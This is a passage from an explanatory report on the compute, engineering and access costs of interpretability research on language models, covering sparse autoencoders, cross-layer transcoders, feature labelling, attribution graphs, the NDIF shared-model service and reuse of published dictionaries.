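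Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first release, and training over a trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as in the largest model it covers. But the largest open-weight models are about 60 times the size of Gemma 3 27B, and the job on Kimi K2 Thinking in the previous section saved activations from only one layer.

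### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* approximates an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few features at a time. When researchers hold the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is a simple multiplication, so they can trace a computation from feature to feature.

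With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often gets a new feature in layer after layer, and the resulting circuits are long and repetitive. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) reduces this repetition by letting a feature in one layer write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the features a and the imitated MLP output ŷ at layer ℓ as

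a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(m→ℓ) a^m, summed over layers m = 1 to ℓ.

The second equation is what makes CLTs expensive. Each layer needs one encoder of ed² parameters, but every pair of layers needs a decoder of the same size, including each layer paired with itself. That makes L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, for a total of

ed²L(L + 3)/2

parameters. At 6 FLOPs each, and with N ≈ 12Ld², training takes eN(L + 3)/4 FLOPs per token, compared with eN for one SAE or ordinary transcoder per layer. The table uses an expansion factor of 32.

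| Model | Layers | Training cost relative to one SAE per layer | CLT parameters per model parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 4.75 times | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 7.25 times | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11.25 times | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 32.25 times | 172 |

If depth grows in proportion to width, the compute per token needed to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows as N^(4/3), where N is the model's parameter count. Training a CLT therefore takes a larger fraction of pretraining compute as models grow, even at a constant expansion factor. A CLT for Llama 3.1 405B would have about 70 trillion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would take 1,745 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and training would need several times as much memory. Training the CLT on 3 billion tokens would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about twice as much as training Chinchilla.

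Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, estimate the cost for two of Google's open models, assuming that H100 GPUs run at half their top speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 |

The formula above gives results within about 6% of these figures. The second run would take about 1.6% of Gemma 2 9B's pretraining compute, but it is a single run with far fewer features than Gemma Scope, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's team trained CLTs with up to 30 million features, the largest on about 16 billion tokens. The team does not give the cost of the largest CLT, and Anthropic does not publish the model's width or depth.

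A CLT may still be worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than one transcoder per layer on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed fewer features in total. However, CLTs are harder to engineer because they move L times as much data over the network between chips for the same amount of arithmetic on each chip.

### How sparse kernels cut the cost

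Most of the arithmetic in a CLT is multiplication by zero. Only a hundred or so of the millions of features are active at a given token, but the ordinary method multiplies every feature by every decoder it feeds. A *sparse kernel* is a GPU routine that looks up the directions of the active features and adds up only those. Ameisen and colleagues had not built one into their training code, but they estimate that it could reduce the FLOPs by up to a factor of L/2.

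McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels for Gemma Scope 2, and report that the compute then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also saved time by starting each cross-layer transcoder (CLT) from ordinary transcoders they had already trained. Joining these directly would have given the CLT many copies of the same concept, so whenever they kept a feature from an early layer, they skipped the most similar features in later layers.

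Even with sparse kernels, the decoders' parameters take up memory that grows with the square of the model's depth, and McDougall and colleagues had to split them across many chips. Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It also includes a less demanding crosscoder for every model in the family. This crosscoder links four layers of one model, rather than several checkpoints, but cannot trace a computation through the layers in between.

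### A cross-layer transcoder on eight GPUs

Teams outside the large companies can also train a CLT, at least for a small model. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present free software for this and test it on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Their CLT has 65,536 features per layer, an expansion factor of 32. The parameters add up as follows:

| Part | Number of matrices | Parameters |
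|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 16 | 2.1 billion |
| Decoders | 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 | 18.3 billion |
| Total | 152 | 20.4 billion |

The dictionary is therefore about 20 times the size of the model. A common training method stores each parameter with its gradient and two running averages, which takes 16 bytes per parameter at full precision. Training the CLT this way would take 326 GB, too much for one 80 GB GPU, so the software splits the features across GPUs and adds up their contributions to the output.

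Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. That is 136 GPU-hours, or about $400 at the assumed price. The formula gives 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the run, which would take 20 GPU-hours at half the GPUs' top speed. The rest of the time probably went to loading data and moving it between GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues' estimates may also be too low for anyone without their engineering.

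Disk space was a problem too, because a CLT needs activations from every layer. The software reduced the saved activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB by rounding each number to one byte and then compressing the files. The rounding introduces a 12.5% error in the activations, so it may hide weak features. The software also switches to a sparse method once few enough features are active. At an expansion factor of 32, this method is more efficient below about 100 active features, a level the Llama run reached a third of the way through training.

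The result is useful but incomplete. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain about 70% to 80% of the variation in MLP outputs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, the altered model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would be higher on easy text. To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the CLT misses as an error term. This makes the output match the original model's exactly but leaves that part of the computation unexplained.

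### Paying another model to write the labels

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabelled directions, one for each feature. As with neurons, researchers can have a language model write each label from texts that activate the feature. They usually then test the label, for example by giving a second model the label and a mixture of texts and having it predict which texts activate the feature.

In July 2024, EleutherAI calculated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own method cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $1,300 with the open-weight Llama 3.1. Most of the saving came from a simpler test. In the earlier test, the scoring model had to predict the feature's activation at every token, which took about 24,000 tokens of input for five example texts. In the new one, it only answers yes or no for each text, which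 takes fewer than 800. For a million features, the cost of scoring with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from $96,000 to $2,540, and writing the labels cost $3,400.

At the same price per feature, labelling the 30 million features of the first Gemma Scope would have cost about $26,000 with Llama or $170,000 with Claude. Training its dictionaries would take 35,000 GPU-hours on H100s at half speed, or about $105,000. Labelling can therefore cost as much as training, but its cost grows more slowly with model size. One dictionary per layer gives eLd features in total, which scales as N^(2/3) if depth grows in proportion to width. At the same expansion factor, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 4.6 times as many labels.

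The labels may also get worse. EleutherAI found that labels for an SAE on Llama 3 8B scored lower than those for GPT-2, and suggested that the features might need more complex explanations or that the SAE's smaller expansion factor might be the cause. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" was too broad, but it still got a high score because the test mainly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the feature is active. They warn that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. EleutherAI also asked a model to write new sentences from the labels, and for many labels the sentences did not activate the feature.

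Some features can't be labelled well from input text. EleutherAI found one in a small Pythia model that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. Its role became clear only from its effect on the output, where it made words such as "she" and "her" more likely.

Even an accurate label does not show that the feature reflects something the model learned. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the problem. A model with random parameters has learned nothing, so a score that does not distinguish it from a trained model is weak evidence of understanding.

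### Choosing features before labelling them

A researcher can explain one behaviour without labelling the whole dictionary. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) first selects the features that matter for a task and labels only those. The method applies attribution patching to the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

Tests of the method used CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on the task with the two names. The 100 features that the method selected matched the output as closely as about 4,000 chosen at random from the active features. A refined version also checks whether features just below the cutoff become more useful when combined with those already selected. With 50 features, it did about as well as the basic version with 75, which cuts the cost of labelling by a third.

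Those 50 features recovered only 30% of the preference for the right name in Llama and 34% in Gemma, while 200 features recovered 43% and 55%. The limit on the number of features applies to each prompt separately, and different prompts select different features, so a whole task needs more labels than a single prompt. Studying a single task still takes fewer labels than covering the entire dictionary, but a search for unexpected features needs them all.

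### The time it takes to read a circuit

Once a CLT exists, researchers can draw an *attribution graph* for a prompt, in which each node is an active feature and each connection shows how much one feature adds to another. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the connections with one backward pass for each feature. With 100 active features per token, a 100-token prompt has about 10,000 active features. For Llama 3.1 405B, 10,000 backward passes would take about 27 minutes on the idealised machine in the previous section, a little more than patching every head. Researchers can reduce this time by starting with the features that most affect the answer and stopping after enough of them.

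The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, which is far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least important parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections but explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The reduced graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher goes through them in an interactive viewer, compares the labels with example texts and groups similar features by hand. At one minute per node, a graph with 300 nodes would take five hours, and it explains only one answer to one prompt. Chen and colleagues concentrate on circuits of at most 200 features because they consider larger ones, such as those with 400 or more, too hard for people to follow.

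The researcher then has to check the explanation by changing features in the original model, since the CLT may compute the same answer differently. The graph shows what information the attention heads moved between tokens, but not why they attended to those tokens, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. In the circuit for choosing "Mary", the graph would leave out the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers.

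### Whether a cheaper probe would do

A probe is the obvious alternative for many practical questions, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Suppose a researcher trains one on 5,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. Running the sentences through Gemma 2 9B takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and training the probe itself adds almost nothing. Training an SAE with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens from a single layer takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and producing the activations takes another 1.4 × 10²⁰. The total is about 100,000 times the compute used for the probe.

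The published evidence does not show that spending more improves detection. Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance on classification and steering among the limitations that other researchers have found in SAEs. McDougall and colleagues, who trained the largest open collection of SAEs, say it is still an open question whether SAEs can compete with simple baselines on practical tasks, and how steering with SAE features compares with steering with simpler vectors.

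Gao and colleagues found a more favourable result. On 61 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether they are in a given language, the best single feature of an SAE predicted the answer better than the best single number in the residual stream. But an ordinary probe would be a much stronger baseline, because it combines all the numbers in the residual stream.

To train a probe, researchers must know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for, and researchers can use one dictionary to study many questions. This makes SAEs more promising for exploring a model than for detecting something already known, provided the dictionary is large enough to contain the relevant concept.

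## Who can study the internals of large models today?

Studying a model's internals requires access to its activations and enough hardware to run it. Researchers need the developer's permission to access the activations of a closed model, so even a university with a large grant can't patch an attention head in Claude without it. Researchers who study open-weight models are limited instead by the cost of hardware and engineering. This cost is low for small models, and a student with one GPU can patch every attention head in a small Pythia model.

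### What developers can do with their own models

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have access to their own models and the hardware to run them. By 2021, Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon allows researchers to run any code on the model, so sharing a copy is unsafe and each user needs their own. Few universities could afford this for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

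Only the developer's researchers could have trained the dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku or run Lindsey's experiments with injected thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular character positions in a line of text and that together help the model predict where the line will break.

Outsiders can check such a finding only indirectly, by looking for the same thing in an open model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this with one of Google's ready-made transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. In one layer they found eight features with a clear peak at some character position, and seven of them closely followed the activity of a single neuron. So Claude is not the only model with features of this kind. But the result doesn't test what Gurnee and colleagues reported about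 Haiku. A failure to find such features wouldn't have refuted that report, because the cause could have been Gemma's size, its training or the dictionary.

Dictionaries for closed models are also hard for outsiders to check. A dictionary's features depend partly on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on the same layer with different random seeds, most features in one had no close match in the other. Anyone can train a second dictionary on an open model and see which features recur, but only Anthropic can do this for Claude.

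Outsiders could do more if companies offered an interface that returned activations and gradients. Bucknall and Trager called for more transparent interfaces in 2023. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could provide such an interface while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. The researchers' own service gives access only to open-weight models.

### Which open models researchers study

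Even where access is free, most researchers have not studied the most capable models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers to measure this. They started from the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' overview of interpretability and kept those from 2019 onwards that reported experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. If a model had no published score, as with many older ones, they estimated it from models of similar size.

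Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although stronger open models existed. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The sample covers the field only up to 2024 and comes from the citations of one overview. Because that overview explains methods, it may over-represent papers that introduced a method on a small model. The survey also excludes papers that studied only purpose-built networks or closed models, so it leaves out experiments on toy models and much of the work inside companies. Some gap is also inevitable because a paper on a new model takes months to write.

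A count of papers can't show why researchers chose the models they did. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure barriers were the reason. However, one of the capable smaller models they recommend, Yi-34B, takes up 68 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it barely fits on one 80 GB GPU. Some researchers who chose weaker models probably didn't have a GPU that large. Others may have wanted to build on earlier work on GPT-2, or may have had a question that a small model could answer.

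*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists 16 studies that describe a model's neurons, features, heads or circuits in words. The largest model named as an object of study has 9 billion parameters. In 13 of the 16 studies, researchers used a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose internals outsiders can't study, to write at least some of the descriptions.

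The list covers one branch of the field and is not a random sample. It leaves out Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's on GPT-4, which Feldhus and Kopf cite elsewhere. Some newer studies, including the introspection tests on Qwen3-235B and Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, have used much larger open models.

### What recent studies cost

The crosscoder study by Bayazit and colleagues shows that a useful experiment can require little compute. They trained each crosscoder on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, which took about 6 hours to compare two checkpoints and about 12 to compare three. They report nine two-way comparisons and three three-way comparisons, each with three random seeds, or about 270 GPU-hours in total. The experiments needed little compute because the models had only about a billion parameters, and the team studied one layer of each with a dictionary of 16,384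 features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used more, by their estimate 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200 GPUs, although the items they list add up to about 900 to 1,020. Training runs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours, and five sets of transcoders covering all its layers took another 140. The total excludes exploratory runs that produced no published numbers. They also made more than 70,000 calls to Claude models to judge how easy it was to tell features apart.

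The table compares these studies with two from the previous sections, at the same assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Work | Model | GPUs used together | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues: crosscoders | Three models of about 1 billion parameters | 1 | 270 | $810 |
| Draye and colleagues: a cross-layer transcoder | Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 136 | $408 |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski: transcoders and tests | Mostly Gemma 3 4B | 1 for a typical training run | 1,000–1,200 | $3,000–$3,600 |
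| Goodfire: saving activations from one layer | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 8 for each copy of the model | 480 | $1,440 |

The rows cover different amounts of work. Goodfire's covers a single final run that trained no dictionary, while Shabalin and Piotrowski's covers most of a research project. Still, the comparison shows that studying a very large model doesn't always take a very large number of GPU-hours. Goodfire could have done its run in two and a half days on just one of its eight-GPU machines. For a small lab, the harder part would be getting eight suitable GPUs at once and finding engineers who could modify the inference server.

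Researchers with small budgets can also do more by reusing tools that others have paid to train. Shabalin and Piotrowski analysed models with up to 27 billion parameters, largely by using 13 transcoders that other groups had trained and released. Six came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. Training the dictionaries of the first Gemma Scope would take about 35,000 H100 GPU-hours, roughly 30 times the budget of the whole transcoder study.

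### The GPUs that academics have

A typical academic could run the experiments on small models but not the one on Kimi K2 Thinking. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. In the same survey, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so they couldn't rent more GPUs, even for a week.

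How large a model four GPUs can hold depends on their memory. Four with 80 GB each can hold a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, but four desktop GPUs with 24 GB each can't. A survey for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) therefore asked academics how much memory their GPUs had, as well as how many they could use and for how long.

Universities own more GPUs than any one researcher can use. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a typical shared system as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Researchers submit jobs to a queue and often wait a long time. The wait is a problem for patching, because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next. A job that needs eight GPUs may also wait longer than eight separate one-GPU jobs.

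The situation in Australia seems similar. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of research computing, or about one for every three users. This average includes users in every field, many of whom may not need a GPU. Many institutions have chosen machines with four GPUs each, most often A100s. A model that needs more than four GPUs must run across several of these machines, and slow connections between them would slow it down.

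### What public programmes offer

Public programmes give some researchers access to more hardware than their own university has. The largest US programme specifically for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre is still deciding how the permanent resource will operate, so it is not yet clear whether it will offer groups of GPUs large enough for the biggest open models.

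An older NSF programme called ACCESS gives researchers in all fields of science time on supercomputers. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through a competitive review. Researchers at more than 2,000 institutions have used it, but access has been uneven. From 2014 to 2023, universities in the top US category for research activity accounted for about 71% of the users of these national resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The programme's current award ends in 2027.

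Allen and Taufer argue that applying for resources is itself a burden, which falls hardest on people with heavy teaching loads and little administrative help. The share of proposals that the NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, so researchers now submit more unsuccessful proposals, on average, for each one funded. These figures cover far more than interpretability, but a small interpretability group faces the same competition. It also has to predict how much computing it will need, which is difficult before anyone has tried a method on a large model.

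The NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built for experiments on model internals. Researchers can run experiments on shared copies of open models without setting up the hardware themselves. NDIF runs mainly on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, and its early tests included a pilot programme with Llama 3.1 405B. A service like this addresses the shortage of GPUs and engineers more directly than a grant of computing time does. No public programme described here gives researchers access to the internals of a closed model.

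### Companies between the two groups

Goodfire has more hardware and engineering than most universities, so it can study the largest open models, but it has no more access to the internals of Claude or GPT models than they do. Its description of how it saves activations can help other groups, although they would still need the machines and someone to adapt the software.

The groups also overlap. Industry collaborations and student internships give some academics access to clusters at Google, Meta and NVIDIA with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*. Shabalin took part in Anthropic's fellowship programme while affiliated with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Piotrowski works at Anthropic. Another company, White Circle, provided their computing. But they studied open models, so people with no connection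 to Anthropic can repeat their experiments.

Outsiders who rely on company support are limited by which models a company releases and which dictionaries it trains. The 13 ready-made transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated are all for dense models, while most leading open models are mixture-of-experts models. The researchers trained their own transcoders on Qwen 3.5 35B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, but they describe this part of their work as preliminary. Even a free model with a trillion parameters may therefore lack the tools that make a smaller one easy to study.

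### Does cost hold the field back?

Cost clearly rules out some experiments, such as training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.1 405B on four GPUs. The 184-paper survey and the small number of GPUs that academics can use are evidence that cost also holds back the field more broadly. The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, because many of the papers studied models much smaller than the largest a single high-end GPU can hold. Habit, convenience or the research question may have influenced the choice of those models as much as money did.

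Open models may follow closed ones closely enough for outsiders to study most of the same abilities a little later. The introspection research supports this, since researchers have found related behaviour in open models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. But an open model that soon matches a closed one's test scores may not produce the behaviour through the same mechanism. A short lag also wouldn't close the gap Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured between the best open models and the models researchers actually studied. Closed models were further ahead still. If a new closed model has a dangerous ability, waiting for an open model with the same ability may take too long.

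Another reply, supported by strong evidence, is that much good work needs only one GPU. Wang and colleagues explained most of a behaviour in GPT-2 small, and Bayazit and colleagues followed features through training for under $1,000 at the assumed price. Such studies can develop methods and test general ideas about how networks work. They can't explain behaviours that small models lack, such as the multiple-choice answering that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla. The evidence therefore shows that good research is possible on a small budget, but leaves open whether cost prevents research on the most capable models.

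Good ideas may also be scarcer than computing power. The richest companies don't have nearly complete explanations of their models, as they should if money were the main limit. Even OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 loses a good deal of information. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski increased the size of a transcoder from about 32,000 features to a million, but the number of features that recurred with a different seed rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. This suggests that simply paying for larger dictionaries is a poor use of money, although the result covers only one layer and one training method, and a feature that doesn't recur may still be meaningful.

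Skilled people can also make up for some missing hardware. Goodfire's engineers, for example, saved more on the Kimi K2 Thinking job than most labs could save through a discount on GPUs. Lieberum and colleagues had access to Chinchilla and the computing power to run it, but still found their analysis labour-intensive. These cases show that expertise matters a great deal, but not that trained people are scarcer than GPUs. That would require knowing how many capable researchers lack hardware and how much hardware goes unused because there is no one to use it.

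Cost seems to limit which open models people study more than it limits the amount of good research. For closed models, the main limit is permission, which cheaper computing would not change. Researchers could directly test whether cost explains why some groups study small models by giving those groups free access to large ones, along with engineering help, and seeing whether they switch. If most of them kept working on GPT-2 and Pythia, cost would be a poor explanation for their choice.

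## What makes this research cheaper, and what does each saving give up?

Attribution patching reduces the computation an experiment needs, but researchers still need GPUs that can hold the model, people who can make the software work across those GPUs and, to study features, a trained dictionary. They can reduce these needs by sharing a loaded model, reusing other people's dictionaries, asking a narrower question or training a model that is easier to explain.

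### Sharing one loaded model

A private copy of a large model is idle most of the time. Suppose 20 researchers each need Llama 3.1 405B to compute for 20 minutes a day, in short bursts. If each has a private copy, they need at least 220 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Together they use the model for under seven hours a day, so they could share one copy on eleven GPUs.

Each researcher wants to change the activations in a different way, but it is unsafe to let strangers run any code they like on a shared machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues address this by separating the experiment from the model. Their software library, NNsight, records an experiment as an *intervention graph*, which lists the operations to perform and how they depend on one another. Their public service, NDIF, then runs the graph on a model it has already loaded.

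One of their examples patches Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts are "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of", and the aim is to copy the residual stream at the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Louvre" after an early layer:

1. The researcher writes the patch in a few lines of PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks. NNsight records each operation without executing it.
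2. Two kinds of connection link the graph to the model. A *getter* takes a value out of the model's computation, here the stream at "Colosseum", and a *setter* puts one back in, here at "Louvre". The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a setter can't change a layer using a value that the model computes from that layer's output.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. If the model is split across several GPUs, NDIF assembles the complete activation, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result again.
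4. NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save, such as the logits. The model now completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

The third step saves researchers most of the work that sharding usually creates. NNsight can also do a trial run with placeholders that have the right shapes but no values, which catches many mistakes before the experiment uses a GPU.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the times in seconds on a private copy of each model and on NDIF. OPT is an older family of open-weight models from Meta.

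| Model | Setup, private copy | Setup, NDIF | Patching, private copy | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves time only because the researcher doesn't have to load the model. The patching itself was slower on NDIF for every model, because the request and the result travel over a network. A private copy that stays loaded would make up its loading time after about 114 batches with Llama 3.1 70B, and after eight or nine with the 8B model. For a long study, the reason to use NDIF is that the researcher doesn't need to own or rent the GPUs. NNsight saves no computing by itself, and on private hardware it patched about as fast as three other libraries.

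An earlier service called Petals shares the cost differently, by spreading a model's layers over volunteers' computers. To change an activation, a researcher has to download it, edit it and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private versions of both services on the same GPU, over a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast for ordinary model use, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it avoids these transfers. For a 1,000-token text, the residual stream after one layer of Llama 3.1 405B is about 33 MB, which would take over half a second each way on that connection. NDIF can instead calculate the logit difference on the server and return a single number.

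People who share a copy of a model also have to wait for each other. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled their requests one after another. If 100 people each sent the 70B model a batch like the one in the table at the same moment, the last would wait over three minutes. That is tolerable for a quick patch, but a shared copy is a poor place to save activations for billions of tokens, because that would keep everyone else waiting for hours.

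The host also decides which models to load. In April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, all free to use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* showed Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and offered to load other open models on demand, including training checkpoints. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. The largest open models now have a trillion parameters, and none of the models named on these pages is that large. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded hardware is for people with a US affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run NNsight on their own machines. Researchers can't study closed models this way unless the developers adopt a similar system.

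### Reusing other people's dictionaries

Dictionaries of features are expensive to train, and the software for using them is expensive to write, but both are almost free to copy. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced circuit-tracer, a free library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. The library also has an interface on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

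The user chooses a model, a set of ready-made transcoders and a prompt, and the library provides the tools for every later step, from drawing the graph to changing features in the original model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that it works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open software for finding feature circuits had reached 2 billion. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and moves them to the GPU only when needed. Gemma 2 2B then fits on the free GPUs in Google Colab, and larger models need up to about 40 GB of GPU memory. People who use Neuronpedia instead don't need a GPU or any code.

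Given "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44%. The graph for this prompt contains features for Texas, which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. Hanna and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activity of the Texas features by −4 and switching on features for California at ten times their usual strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiment also shows that their finding extends to a model that outsiders can check.

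Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report in a joint review that people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. The website's first graphs for Gemma used transcoders from the original Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries would cost about $105,000 to train at the price assumed earlier. Even if the cost of the entire collection were divided among these graphs alone, it would come to about $15 each. The count shows that people use the tools, but it is weak evidence of how much they learn, since making a graph takes a few clicks and interpreting one can take hours.

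People who train dictionaries can also save engineering work by training a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders gave more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. A team that trains the simpler kind therefore gives up some completeness, though perhaps not very much.

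### The price of shared dictionaries

Researchers tend to study the models that already have dictionaries. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia offered graphs for only two models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's second Gemma Scope later added transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but even these models are small compared with the leading open ones. Lindsey and colleagues note that the behaviours people have studied with the open tools are often less interesting than those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the models studied are weaker.

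Analysis still costs money even when the dictionary is free. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests building attribution graphs with transcoders that have about 16,000 features per layer, instead of the richer ones with 262,000, because computing can become very expensive, especially for the larger models.

Everyone who uses a dictionary inherits its mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many graphs so much of the computation runs through error terms that nobody can trace the important part. Other mistakes are more troublesome because they leave no visible gap. For example, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using operations like those of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of numbers. A transcoder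 isn't trained to preserve the shape in which the model stores numbers, so it can break one smooth structure into many pieces.

Research groups using the same transcoders would all see the lookup table, so their agreement would not be independent evidence for it. They could check the result by repeating the analysis with a different kind of dictionary or by patching the model directly, but either check would add back some of the cost that sharing saved.

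Each graph explains a single answer, so it can show how the model computed 57 + 39 but not how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, a researcher has to compare many graphs, and neither circuit-tracer nor Neuronpedia automates the comparison.

### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers save far more compute when they can ask a narrower question. In the earlier example, training a probe to detect a known property took about 100,000 times less compute than training an SAE, and making a steering vector takes just as little. Researchers often make one by running the model on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's. With 100 prompts of 20 tokens in each set, this takes 7.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs on Gemma 2 9B, or less than a tenth of a second on the idealised machine used earlier.

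Both methods are limited to properties the researcher chose to look for, and the results sometimes reflect other properties too, because the two sets of prompts may differ in unintended ways. If the polite prompts are longer, the vector may partly represent length. If adding the vector makes the model more polite, the direction can influence the answer, but the researcher still doesn't know which heads and MLPs normally produce politeness, or how.

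### Sparse autoencoders at intervals

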